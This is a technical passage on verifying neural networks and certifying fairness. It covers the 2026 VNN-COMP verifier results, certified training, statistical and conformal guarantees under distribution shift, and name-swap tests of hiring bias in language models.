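### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP gives every tool the same networks and properties, a time limit for each case, and a choice of cloud computers of equal cost. A correct proof or valid counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and an undecided case earns nothing. A tool that guesses therefore loses points unless it is right at least 15 times for every mistake. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on the 2025 round, whose main track had 16 sets of problems. The main track grew to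 24 sets in 2026.

The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses linear bounds with branch and bound. It decided 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. That rate may not hold for the questions developers face in practice, because some of the people who proposed problems removed the easy cases, and others built artificial networks just to test the tools.

Verifiers have become much faster. When researchers first checked the ACAS Xu properties, some cases took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 cases within a limit of about two minutes per case.

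The largest network in the competition was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties specified for VGG16, which allowed changes to anything from a single pixel to the entire image. But a network's parameter count is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. No tool proved any of the 45 properties specified for some traffic-sign classifiers with one or two million parameters, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of those properties.

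Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are harder to verify than ReLU networks because they contain more kinds of nonlinear operation. One set of problems in the competition uses two transformers that classify small images. They have only two and three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters each, compared with billions in large language models. Although their designers deliberately shrank them, α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of their 200 properties.

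### Mistakes and rounding errors

A verifier is a program, so it may have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave a wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample at least once. Agate did so 955 times, partly because a last-minute bug corrupted its counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94 such results, nnenum had 58 and α,β-CROWN had one. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none in 3,108 decided cases, although its two developers used the AI coding tool Claude Code to write it over two months.

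A false proof is more dangerous than an invalid counterexample, which anyone can detect by running the network on it. Usually nobody knows the right answer in advance, so the organizers can catch a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. One tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200 properties of the two small transformers, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. No tool found a counterexample to any of them, but the designers of these problems had already removed the cases where a standard search found one. They warn that the problems may not reveal unsound tools.

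Some problem sets have answers fixed in advance to catch such errors. α,β-CROWN's only mistake was on a set with deliberately hidden counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues also hope to eventually require tools to output their proofs, so that a separate program could check them.

Many verification methods assume exact real numbers, but computers round them to limited precision. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that met the conditions within a small tolerance, which in effect changed the property being checked. One tool could prove the original property while another reported a counterexample just outside the permitted input region, and the rules could count both results as correct.

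In 2026 a counterexample had to lie strictly inside the region, and the organizers computed its output with one fixed version of the software. If the output came within 0.0001 of violating the property, the tool kept its points, but the organizers didn't count an opposing proof as wrong. Borderline results can still change with the software or hardware, so a deployed network might break a property proved by a tiny margin. The first example above doesn't have this problem, because its bound of 1 is well below 1.5.

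### The cost in accuracy

Many ordinary image classifiers can't be proved robust because a tiny change to the image changes the label. Certified training addresses this by including output bounds in the training objective, so that the network learns to give stable answers with tight bounds.

Ladner and colleagues give results for six networks trained this way, each tested on 10,000 images with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet are standard collections of small photographs. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which the verifier proves that no permitted change alters the label.

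| Images and permitted change | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Normal | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Normal | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Normal | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

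With a permitted change of 2/255, the normal CIFAR-10 network labels 83.5% of images correctly, but the guarantee covers only 66.0%. Training for changes of up to 8/255 lowers standard accuracy by another 26 points, and the guarantee then covers about a third of images.

The undecided cases also make it hard to compare networks. At 2/255 the wide network has the lower certified accuracy, but the verifier ran out of time on far more of its images. If every undecided image were stable, the wide network would reach 74.6% and the normal one 72.6%, so the wide network could be the more robust of the two.

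### Proofs of individual fairness

A proof of individual fairness extends the matched-pair test to every possible person. If s is the protected attribute and x is everything else in a person's record, the property is

f(x, s₁) = f(x, s₂) for every x and every pair of values s₁ and s₂.

The two-input network from Ma and colleagues fails this test if x₁ is the protected attribute and the system accepts people who score zero or more. With x₂ = 0, a person with x₁ = 4 scores 0.2 and is accepted, while an otherwise identical person with x₁ = 8 scores −0.6 and is rejected.

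Fairify, which Biswas and Rajan published in 2023, was an early verifier for this property in neural networks. It divides the space of possible people into thousands of parts and uses a constraint solver to look for an unfair pair in each. *Correct-By-Construction* (Zhang and Sun, 2025) reports that Fairify found unfair pairs in 19 of 25 classifiers commonly used in fairness research and left the other six undecided. For one income classifier, Fairify took almost three hours to examine 21 of 16,000 parts, finding unfair pairs in 15 and leaving six undecided.

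A single unfair pair anywhere is enough to refute the property, so a refutation doesn't show how many people the unfairness affects, which varies by model. Zhang and Sun trained networks in the ordinary way and switched the protected attribute of each person in the test data. Switching gender changed the income prediction for 4% of people. In data on law students, it changed the prediction of whether they would pass the bar exam for 74%.

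Zhang and Sun tried to build fairness in from the start, beginning with a network whose weights were all close to zero. Such a network isn't much use, but its fairness is easy to prove. Fairify proved it for six datasets, taking between 2 and 38 minutes for each. During training, they randomly replaced protected attributes at a rate chosen so that the updates should not favor any value of the attribute. Their main networks had five hidden layers with 124 units in total, and they also trained one with about 8.4 million parameters.

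In their tests of the main networks, switching the protected attribute never changed a decision. Average accuracy fell only from 80.8% to 80.2%, though on the COMPAS reoffending data it fell from 72.5% to 67.8%. But their theorem establishes only that each training step preserves fairness in expectation, and its proof relies on an approximation for small steps, so a particular training run could still make a network less fair. They report verifier results only for the networks before training, so their evidence about the finished networks is weaker than a direct proof.

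Ma and colleagues instead repair a network that is already unfair. They choose 100 people from the training data and, for each, define a set of everyone who differs from that person only in the protected attribute. They first adjust the network to narrow the bounds on its internal values across each set. Then a solver finds the smallest change to the last layer that provably gives everyone in a set the same decision. The method can also treat people as similar if they differ slightly in another respect, such as working one hour more per week.

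Before the repair, an average of 9.2% of the 100 people belonged to a set with unequal decisions. The repair reduced this to zero in all nine combinations of dataset and attribute, whereas three earlier methods left between 2.8% and 3.6%. The repair took 18 seconds on average and lowered accuracy by 2.3 points. The proof covers only the 100 people and those similar to them. Across the full datasets, the measured unfair share fell from 10.6% to 0.4%, but this reduction is not proven, and programs that search for unfair pairs still found some in most of the repaired networks.

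Text is harder to handle because a sentence isn't a list of numbers with natural ranges. Researchers therefore work with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words or sentences. In one set of VNN-COMP problems, the task is to check whether a small classifier gives the same answer throughout the smallest box that contains the embeddings of several rewordings of a sentence. The classifiers detect, for example, whether a user is asking if they are talking to a machine. α,β-CROWN proved 418 of the 1,080 properties and found counterexamples to the other 662. Some of these counterexamples may be harmless, because a box can contain points that don't correspond to any sentence.

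Chen, Ladner and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models That Walk the Talk*, certified gender fairness in small transformers that predict a person's income from a written description. They first trained the embeddings of words such as "male" and "female" to be almost identical. For each of 50 descriptions, they then calculated how far every word's embedding could move without changing the prediction, and checked that this distance was large enough to cover the related gender words.

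A model with 8 transformer blocks passed for 90% of the descriptions and a model with 10 blocks for only 12%, although both had a test accuracy of 88%. The method can't show whether the larger model is less fair or its bounds are too loose to prove that it is fair. Chen and colleagues left out BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, because verifying it was intractable. Their models also only sort text into two classes, so the results don't cover fairness in text that a model writes.

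### Which changes a proof survives

A proof about every input in a region doesn't depend on how common each input is, so it still holds if a hospital's patients get older or a lender's applicants get poorer. It also holds if prevalence changes, or even if the relation between features and outcomes does, because the proven property doesn't involve outcomes. The proof therefore holds under more kinds of change than equalized odds, which is guaranteed to hold when only prevalence changes.

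But the proof covers only the property as written. Suppose someone had proved that the first version of Epic's sepsis model gave the same score to patients who differed only in race. The proof would have remained valid in April 2020, when COVID-19 was causing false alerts and Michigan switched the model off, because a model can have that property and still be equally wrong about patients of every race.

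A model that never receives a person's race automatically satisfies the pairwise property for race, but it may still treat racial groups very differently by relying on features that correlate with race, such as postal code. Chen and colleagues cite research showing that removing a protected attribute can make a model more biased. A stronger property would let the correlated features vary too, but someone would then have to decide which differences between people may legitimately affect the decision.

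A proof also covers only the inputs in region P and one exact set of weights. If P includes only people who work between 1 and 100 hours a week, the proof doesn't cover someone whose record shows zero. Four hospitals that each fine-tune a sepsis model would need four proofs. Outsiders need the weights to run a verifier, unless the developer supplies a cryptographic proof that keeps the weights hidden.

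A statistic that summarizes many proofs can depend on the population of inputs, even if no individual proof does. For example, the CIFAR-10 network's certified accuracy of 66.0% is an average over test images. Those proofs remain valid wherever the network is used, but a smaller share of new images might have such a proof. The operator can run the verifier on each new image to check whether the network's answer is stable, but this does not show whether the answer is correct.

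A property can also describe a particular distribution shift. In one VNN-COMP problem set, a generator network produces slanted versions of handwritten digits, and the verifier checks whether a classifier reads all of them correctly. α,β-CROWN proved this for 64 of 72 cases and refuted it for the other eight. The guarantee covers only the kinds of slant that the generator can produce.

### Group fairness needs a population model

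Demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity compare rates that depend on how many people of each kind are in the population. A proof about the model alone therefore cannot establish them, except in trivial cases such as a model that accepts everyone.

A hypothetical lender accepts anyone with an income of at least $30,000. The rule ignores group membership, so it satisfies the pairwise property. Incomes in group A are spread evenly between $20,000 and $60,000, and incomes in group B evenly between $10,000 and $50,000, so the lender accepts 75% of group A and 50% of group B. If fairness requires group B's acceptance rate to be at least 80% of group A's, the rule fails, because the ratio is 67%. If everyone in group B earned $6,000 more, the lender would accept 65% of them and the same rule would pass, with a ratio of 87%.

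Verifiers for group fairness therefore take two inputs, the decision rule and a population model that gives the probability of each combination of features. Chen and colleagues name two examples, FairSquare (2017) and VeriFair (2019). FairSquare computes increasingly tight bounds on the probabilities involved until the bounds show whether the ratio is high enough. VeriFair draws simulated people from the population model until it can decide with a small risk of error chosen in advance. Both give a rigorous answer about the modeled population, but that answer is useful only if the model resembles the real population.

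An evaluator can make such a result more durable by proving it for a family of populations. In the lending example, suppose group A stays the same and group B's incomes are spread evenly over a range $40,000 wide. The rule then passes whenever the bottom of that range is between $14,000 and $30,000. A lender entering a new region could check this condition from applicants' incomes, without waiting to see who repays. Equalized odds and predictive parity would take more work, because the population model would also have to describe how incomes relate to repayment, which the lender can't check without repayment data.

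## Statistical certificates and the changes they allow for

A lender's repayment data covers only a sample of people, and rates in a sample differ by chance from rates in the whole population. A statistical certificate accounts for this by bounding an error rate or fairness gap with stated confidence, and an evaluator can often compute one without access to the model's weights. The basic bound covers only the population the sample came from. Several extensions also cover other populations, but each allows for only some kinds of change.

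### The exact binomial bound

Suppose an evaluator draws n cases independently from a population and the system gets E of them wrong. If the true error rate were p, the chance of seeing E errors or fewer would be

F(E; n, p) = sum over i from 0 to E of C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i),

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases out of n. This chance falls steadily as p rises, because a worse system is less likely to make so few errors. Exactly one value of p makes it equal to 5%, and that value is the 95% upper bound on the error rate. The bound can be too low only if the sample has so few errors that, at the true error rate, a result that good would occur less than 5% of the time. By definition, that happens in at most 5% of samples.

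If the system makes no errors, the sum has a single term, (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound on p is about 3/n. A system that handles 300 cases without a failure therefore has an error rate below about 1%, with 95% confidence. The same calculation determines how many miles a self-driving car must drive to show that it rarely crashes.

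To certify an error rate below 10% with 95% confidence, the evaluator needs 29 error-free cases. A system with a 10% error rate would get through n cases without an error with probability 0.9^n, which must be at most 0.05. This probability is 0.052 for 28 cases and 0.047 for 29.

But a good system may well fail this test. One with a true error rate of 5% gets through 29 cases without a mistake only 23% of the time. For such a system to pass more often, the evaluator has to test more cases and tolerate some errors. With 179 cases, the evaluator can grant the certificate if at most 11 are wrong, and a system with a 5% error rate passes about 81% of the time. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this probability the certificate's availability.

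The bound assumes that the cases are independent. If an agent attempts each of 40 tasks five times and always fails on the same tasks, the 200 results carry little more information than 40 would. The evaluator must also finalize the system and its decision threshold before seeing the test results. Otherwise they could try many thresholds and report the one that happened to look best.

A certificate for a fairness gap needs more data because both groups' rates are uncertain. The invented sepsis alarm caught 120 of 200 sepsis cases in group A and 60 of 100 in group B, a true positive rate of 60% for each group in the sample. The standard error of the difference is √(0.24/200 + 0.24/100), or 6 percentage points, so the 95% interval for the gap runs from about −12 to +12 points. Narrowing the interval to ±5 points would take about 5,500 patients in each group instead of 1,000.

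### What it costs to certify every group

Priye and colleagues study systems that act only when a confidence score is high enough and otherwise pass the case to a person. They certify a claim about precision, the share of correct results among the cases the system acts on.

A system that is precise overall may still be unreliable for one group, so an evaluator may want a certificate for each group. If each of 50 certificates had a 5% chance of being wrong, two or three could be wrong on average. To keep the chance of any mistake to at most 5%, the evaluator can divide the 5% equally, allowing each certificate a 0.1% chance of being wrong. The table gives the number of cases needed per group for an 80% chance of certifying that the group's error rate is at most 10%, counting only cases the system acts on.

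| Groups | True error rate | Cases per group | Cases in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 179 | 179 |
| 5 | 5% | 287 | 1,435 |
| 50 | 5% | 450 | 22,500 |
| 500 | 5% | 600 | 300,000 |
| 50 | 9% | 13,407 | 670,350 |

The number of cases needed per group rises slowly with the number of groups, roughly in line with its logarithm. The distance between the true error rate and the limit matters much more. The number of cases grows roughly with the inverse square of this distance, so reducing it from 5 percentage points to 1 multiplies the number needed by about 30.

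Small groups may not get a certificate, however well the system treats them. With 50 groups, a group with n cases and no errors gets a certificate only if 0.9^n is at most 0.001, which requires at least 66 cases. With exactly 66 cases, a system with a 5% error rate has a 3% chance of the perfect record it needs. A missing certificate is therefore weak evidence that the system works badly for a group, but it means that the system passes all the group's cases to a person.

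Priye and colleagues measured how much of its work each of four systems could do under a certificate of 90% precision. The groups in their study were categories of task or content, not groups of people.

| System | Labeled cases available | Groups | Share handled, one overall certificate | Share handled, one certificate per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model choosing software tools | 753 | 4 | 17% | 9% |
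| Comment moderation | 8,000 | 5 | 97% | 85% |
| Skin lesion classifier | 1,003 | 7 | 52% | 46% |
| Film recommendations | 8,000 | 18 | 32% | 4% |

The language model's calls were right 83% of the time, so only the small share it was most confident about could meet a 90% accuracy target. With an 80% target, it could handle 79% of calls under a single certificate and 41% when each category had its own certificate.

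Merging small groups makes certificates easier to obtain. In simulations, the share of cases handled was on average 16 percentage points higher when a planner chose mergers using every group's true error rate than when the merged groups were made similar in size. When the planner had to estimate the error rates from data, the gain was only half a point. Using half of the data to build several candidate groupings and the other half to choose among them raised the average gain to 6 points.

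Merging groups can defeat the purpose of a fairness claim, though, because averaging a small group with a larger one can hide the small group's high error rate. Priye and colleagues advise keeping legally defined and fairness-sensitive groups separate. They also propose giving groups close to certification a larger part of the permitted risk of a wrong certificate. This keeps every group separate and preserves the overall guarantee, but when they had to estimate the error rates, it raised the share handled by only about 1 percentage point.

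### Conformal prediction and risk control

Conformal prediction takes another approach to uncertainty by changing the system's output. Instead of one answer, the system gives a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The method works with any model:

1. Choose a score for how badly an answer fits a case, such as one minus the probability the model gives to that answer.
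2. Compute the score of the right answer for each of n calibration cases, which are labeled cases that the model did not train on.
3. Multiply n + 1 by 0.9, round up to get k, and take the kth smallest score as the threshold. With 99 cases, this is the 90th smallest.
4. For a new case, output every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

The guarantee assumes that the new case comes from the same population as the 99 calibration cases. The score of its right answer is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set includes the right answer. The guarantee doesn't require an accurate model, but a poor model produces larger and less useful sets. With fewer than nine calibration cases, the set has to include every possible answer.

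The 90% is an average over possible calibration samples. With 99 calibration cases, the actual rate for a given threshold varies around 90% with a standard deviation of about 3 points. The 90% is also an average over people. If the sets contain the right answer for 95% of the majority and only 45% of a minority that makes up a tenth of the population, the overall rate is still 90%. Calibrating separately for each group fixes this, but requires enough calibration cases from each group.

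Conformal risk control extends the idea to other kinds of loss, such as the share of a tumor that a scan-reading model fails to mark. The developer makes the system more cautious until

(total loss on the calibration cases + B) / (n + 1) ≤ target,

where B is the largest possible loss on a single case. Adding B allows for the worst possible result on the new case. With 99 calibration cases, a maximum loss of 1 and a target of 10%, the total calibration loss can be at most 9. The expected loss on a new case is then at most 10%, provided that more caution never increases the loss.

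A related method, Learn Then Test, gives a guarantee that holds with a stated confidence rather than on average. Priye and colleagues use it to choose a confidence threshold for each group. They start with a strict threshold and apply the binomial test to progressively looser ones until one fails. The procedure can approve an unsafe threshold only if it wrongly passes the first unsafe one it reaches, so testing many thresholds in a fixed order doesn't increase the risk of approving an unsafe one.

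### Reweighting and adapting

All these guarantees assume that new cases come from the same population as the calibration cases. Weighted conformal prediction relaxes this for covariate shift, where only the mix of inputs changes. It weights each calibration case by how common its inputs are in the new population divided by how common they were in the old one. If patients over 65 go from 20% to 50% of admissions and nothing else about the mix changes, each older patient counts 2.5 times and each younger one 0.625 times. The threshold is then the lowest score that has at least 90% of the total weight at or below it. The total includes the weight of the new case, whose score the method treats as higher than every calibration score as a precaution.

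Reweighting requires that every kind of new input also occurred in the old data, and that the weights are right. An operator can estimate the weights from unlabeled cases, but can't use those cases to confirm that only the inputs changed. Reweighting also makes the calibration data less informative. In the example, 1,000 weighted cases provide roughly as much information as 640 unweighted ones.

Adaptive conformal inference makes no assumption about how the population changes and relies on feedback instead. The system keeps a working error level, a, which determines its threshold. After each case it learns the right answer and updates the level:

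new a = a + g × (target − miss).

Here miss is 1 if the set left out the right answer and 0 if it didn't, and g is a small step size. Each miss lowers a, so the system outputs larger sets. Adding up the updates over T cases gives

average miss rate − target = (first a − last a) / (g × T).

The right-hand side shrinks over time because a can't move far outside the range from 0 to 1. If a falls below 0, the system outputs every answer and can't miss, so a rises again. If a exceeds 1, the system outputs nothing and always misses, so a falls. With a target and starting level of 10% and a step size of 0.01, the average miss rate is guaranteed to be within 1 percentage point of the target after 10,000 cases, but only within about 9 points after 1,000.

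The guarantee covers the average over time, so a hospital's good results in a quiet year could offset a bad month during an epidemic. The method also needs the right answer soon after each case. A lender may wait years to learn whether someone repays, and a hospital that treats patients early may never learn who would have developed sepsis.

### One certificate under two kinds of shift

Priye and colleagues tested how well a certificate holds when the population changes. Their systems sorted requests to a virtual assistant by what the user wanted, with a target precision of 90%. In the original data, 6.25% of requests were out of scope, meaning they matched none of the available categories.

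| Change | Response | Precision | Share of requests handled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope requests rise to 30% | Reweight, using the true shares | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| Out-of-scope requests rise to 30% | Reweight, using estimated shares | 86.7% | 68.7% |
| Outcomes altered, 5% severity | Recalibrate on new labels | 91.3% | 51.7% |
| Outcomes altered, 10% severity | Recalibrate on new labels | No certificate | 0% |

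When out-of-scope requests rose to 30% and the operator did nothing, precision fell to 0.753, so about a quarter of the results were wrong, although the certified limit was a tenth. Reweighting with the true shares restored precision, but the system then handled less than half of the requests, partly because the researchers reproduced the new mix by discarding old cases. Raising the out-of-scope share from 6.25% to 30% this way leaves only about 208 of every 1,000 cases, and these are harder on average. With estimated shares, the system handled more requests but missed its target.

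The researchers changed the relation between inputs and outcomes by turning a fraction of confident, correct results into errors while keeping the requests the same. Reweighting can't help because the inputs are as common as before, so every weight equals 1. New labels restored the precision at 5% severity, with the system again handling about half of the requests. At 10% severity, the system no longer qualified for a certificate and passed every request to a person.

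An operator also has to notice such a change before collecting new labels. In a simulation, a monitor labeled 5% of requests and checked for a change at 40 points. Within 2,000 probes, it detected a change of 2.5% severity only 11.3% of the time. Frequent checking makes detection harder because each check requires stronger evidence to avoid false alarms.

### The worst case among nearby populations

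Reweighting works only if the operator knows what changed. *From Fragile to Certified* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2025) instead bounds the fairness gap in every population within a chosen Wasserstein distance δ of the sample. These populations form a "ball" of radius δ. In its simplest form, the Wasserstein distance between two populations is the smallest average difference in features that can be achieved by pairing the people in one with the people in the other.

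The hypothetical lender with a $30,000 income cutoff shows how an audit of this kind works. It accepts 75% of group A, with incomes spread evenly from $20,000 to $60,000, and 50% of group B, with incomes spread evenly from $10,000 to $50,000. Suppose the groups are the same size and the ball allows incomes to change by $200 per applicant on average. The gap in acceptance rates widens most if group A applicants just below the cutoff earn slightly more and group B applicants just above it earn slightly less. The allowance is enough to move all such applicants within $4,000 of the cutoff across it, because they make up 10% of all applicants and their incomes need to change by $2,000 on average. The gap then rises from 25 percentage points to 45.

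The ball contains infinitely many populations, so nobody can check them one by one. A mathematical result called strong duality replaces the search with a choice of one number, λ:

worst-case gap = minimum over λ ≥ 0 of { λ × δ^q + average over people of [ maximum over x′ of ( f(x′) − λ × d(x, x′)^q ) ] }.

Here x is a person's actual features, x′ is any features the person could have instead, and d is the distance between them. The exponent q sets how heavily large distances count, and the lender example uses q = 1. The function f is a person's contribution to the gap. For an accepted member of group A, f is 1 divided by group A's share of the population; for an accepted member of group B, it is −1 divided by group B's share; and for anyone the lender rejects, it is 0. Running the calculation again with the groups swapped covers gaps in the other direction.

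λ sets the penalty for movement. Each person moves to wherever their contribution to the gap, minus the penalty, is largest, and λ × δ^q is the penalty for the whole allowance. Any λ gives a valid upper bound, and the best λ gives the exact worst case. For the lender, with incomes in thousands of dollars, the formula bounds the increase in the gap by 0.2λ + 1/(20λ). Setting λ to 1 gives 25 points, and the best choice, 0.5, gives the exact worst case of 20 points.

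With a yes-or-no classifier, moving someone matters only if it changes the decision. Ehyaei and colleagues' algorithm therefore computes each person's distance from the decision boundary. It then moves people, starting with those who add the most to the gap per unit of allowance, until the allowance runs out.

The worst case is larger when a group is small. If group B were only 10% of applicants, the same $200 average change could add 33 points instead of 20, because changing much of a small group adds little to the average across all applicants. Shrinking the ball reduces the worst case less than proportionally. An average change of $50, a quarter as large, could still add 10 points, because the applicants nearest the cutoff need the smallest changes to cross it.

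In their experiments, Ehyaei and colleagues first showed how unstable ordinary fairness measurements are. They repeatedly drew 1,000 people from each of eight datasets, and the measured gaps varied widely even for a model trained only once. They then trained 10,000 classifiers on samples of 1,000 home-equity credit applications and compared three gaps between older and younger applicants: the gap in the sample, the worst-case gap within a radius of 0.01, and the gap in the full dataset. The worst-case gap is meant as an upper bound, and it was typically larger than the gap in the full dataset.

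This experiment tested protection against sampling error, because the samples and the full dataset came from the same source. The paper's theorem guarantees this protection only if the sample has more than (α/δ)² cases, where δ is the radius and α is a constant that depends on the family of classifiers. At a radius of 0.01, even α = 1 would require more than 10,000 cases, and the paper's formula for α includes a factor of at least 96. The experimental result is encouraging, but the theorem probably doesn't cover it.

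The ball also leaves out an important kind of change, prevalence shift. Ehyaei and colleagues do not allow anyone's group or true outcome to change, so every population in the ball keeps the original group sizes and the original prevalence within each group. The audit therefore gives no information about prevalence shift. In the earlier example, the acceptance gap grew by 14 points when prevalence in group B rose from 30% to 50%, but the new population lies outside the ball at any radius. The ball does contain some changes in how features relate to outcomes, because the features of people with a given outcome can change.

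### A range of group shares

Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, allow group sizes to change and hold each group's internal make-up fixed. If a system accepts 80% of group A and 40% of group B, and group B's share of the population is s, the overall acceptance rate is

0.8 − 0.4 × s.

The slope, 0.4, is the demographic parity gap. This kind of shift can't change the gap, because each group's acceptance rate stays the same. It does change the overall acceptance rate, which matters if, for example, a program has a fixed number of places.

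Their method keeps the gap small and the overall rate close to a target for every group share in a chosen range. It trains 30 classifiers on data reweighted to different group shares. It then finds the mixture of these classifiers (plus some simpler ones) with the lowest combined error, subject to a limit on the average squared distance between the overall rate and the target. If c is that limit, the distance from the target at group share s is at most

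(√c + sampling error) × (1 + |s − average share| / standard deviation of shares).

With a range from 5% to 95% and the setting used in the main test on census data, the allowed deviation is 0.7 points at either end of the range, and the corresponding limit on the demographic parity gap is 1 point. An allowance for sampling error is added to both.

For the census test, the researchers trained models on data from 80,000 Californians to predict whether a person had a high income. They then applied the models in 11 other states, where the share of White residents ranged from 68% to 95%.

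| Method | Average accuracy | Average gap between racial groups | Largest distance from target rate in any state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 75.1% | 12.2 points | 3.2 points |
| Fairness constraint during training | 76.0% | 7.9 points | 5.5 points |
| Adjustment after training | 75.3% | 4.0 points | 6.9 points |
| Shifty, an earlier method for demographic shift | 65.1% | 0.6 points | 40.3 points |
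| Taturyan and colleagues | 76.4% | 5.2 points | 1.5 points |

The new method stayed closest to the target rate without losing accuracy. But its average gap between groups was 5.2 points, well above the 1-point limit. This is probably because the states differed in more than their racial mix. The guarantee assumes that, within each racial group, residents of other states have the same mix of jobs, education and incomes as Californians.

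A second version of the method varies the groups' shares among true cases and keeps the overall true positive rate near a target. In the same states, its rate stayed within 3.0 points of the target, compared with 6.0 for ordinary training.

A ball of populations can be made large enough to cover changes in group shares, but a worst case bound over the whole ball would then be too loose to be useful. Taturyan and colleagues did the calculation for balls based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a common measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. If the training data are split evenly between two groups, covering every share from 10% to 90% takes a radius of 0.37. A ball that large also contains populations in which a 10% error rate becomes 43%. The guarantee for a range of group shares is much tighter because it assumes that only the shares change.

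### Who decides how much change to allow

Whether a system passes can depend on how much change the certificate allows for. If the lender's applicants may change their incomes by $200 on average, the worst-case gap is 45 points. If no single applicant may change by more than $200, the gap is 26 points. An advertiser could truthfully describe either result as "certified fair for income changes of $200".

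Researchers usually make this choice with little evidence about real populations. Ehyaei and colleagues use a radius of 0.01 in one experiment and list 0.001 in their general settings, without giving a reason for either. Their theory relates the radius to the sample size, which helps with sampling error but not with future changes. Taturyan and colleagues chose their range of group shares by testing several and keeping the one that worked best on validation data. A commercial developer would have a reason to prefer a small allowance, because its system would pass more easily.

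A buyer or regulator could base the choice on how much populations have differed in the past. In the sepsis study, Black patients accounted for 5% of encounters at one health system and 66% at another, so a claim about US hospitals in general should cover at least that range. Group shares are easy to count, but the Wasserstein distance between two populations is very hard to estimate when the data includes many features of each person. The bound in Ehyaei and colleagues' appendix implies that halving the estimation error with 20 features takes about a million times as many cases. Past differences between hospitals also would not have prepared an evaluator for COVID-19.

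Instead of choosing an allowance, a developer can also report the largest change for which the claim holds. If the lender claims an acceptance gap of at most 30 points, the claim holds for average income changes of up to $12.50. A regulator can compare that figure with actual income differences between regions, which are almost certainly larger.

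## Experiments on bias in language models

Language models take text as input, and there is no obvious way to measure how much one population of prompts differs from another. A lender, by contrast, can specify how much incomes may change because income is a number. Formal fairness proofs have also covered only small models so far. Evaluators therefore rely mostly on experiments in which they change one detail of a prompt and compare the answers.

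### A matched-pair test, step by step

Economists used matched-pair tests on human employers long before anyone used them on language models. In a study published in 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job ads in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés, and those with typically White names got 50% more callbacks than those with typically Black names. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran the same kind of test on 14 language models:

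1. Take a real job ad. They used about 6,000 ads for entry-level jobs in the United States.
2. Invent a candidate's education, work history and age, and make two copies of the profile.
3. Put a typically White name on one copy and a typically Black name of the same gender on the other. With four pairs per ad, this gave 24,024 pairs.
4. Show the model the ad and one profile at a time, and ask for a yes or no to a phone interview.
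5. Count the pairs in which the two answers differ.

GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, gave different answers in 1,396 pairs. The White-named candidate got the only yes in 953 of them and the Black-named candidate in 443. The gap in callback rates is therefore

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points.

If b and c are the two counts and n is the number of pairs, the standard error is approximately

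√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n,

which comes to 0.155 points here. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 1.82 to 2.43 points. Gao and colleagues got the same interval by resampling whole job ads, which allows for the fact that four pairs share each ad. Pairing makes the estimate much more precise. If half of all candidates got a callback, a comparison of two unrelated groups of 24,024 people would have a standard error about three times as large.

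Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a yes one time and a no the next. Gao and colleagues set the temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero, so that a repeated prompt nearly always gets the same answer. This setting can hide a bias, because if a change of name lowers the probability of a yes from 95% to 85%, the answer at temperature zero is still yes. An evaluator can instead send each prompt many times at a normal temperature and compare the share of yes answers for each name. Repeated answers about one résumé are not independent, so the evaluator has to treat the résumé or the job ad as the unit when calculating the confidence interval.

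### What a change of name shows

Because the two profiles are otherwise identical, the gap measures the causal effect of swapping the names in these prompts. This is direct evidence about individual fairness in the tested cases, but it does not show whether a model would accept equal shares of real Black and White applicants, whose résumés differ in other ways.

The model might also react to any change in wording, whatever the change means. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) gave 919 medical exam questions to the model DeepSeek-R1. Changing the patient's gender changed 14.9% of the answers, but paraphrasing one sentence changed 14.1%, so the first figure is not evidence that the model is especially sensitive to gender. They then reanalyzed an earlier study that had reported effects of gender and writing style on medical advice, and only 5 of 120 tests showed a larger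 effect than paraphrasing did. This stricter comparison still revealed a clear gender bias in a consistent direction when models had to guess people's occupations from short biographies.

This objection weakens studies that count changed answers more than studies that measure a gap. Random instability would push answers in both directions about equally, so GPT-3.5-turbo's 1,396 differing pairs would split into two groups of about 698, give or take 19. The observed split was 953 to 443, far outside that range.

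Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) point out in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* that names suggest social class as well as race and gender, and can sound more or less foreign. They add that their own design can't separate class from race. Using many names for each group prevents one odd name from skewing the result, but it doesn't help if most of a group's names share the same connotation.

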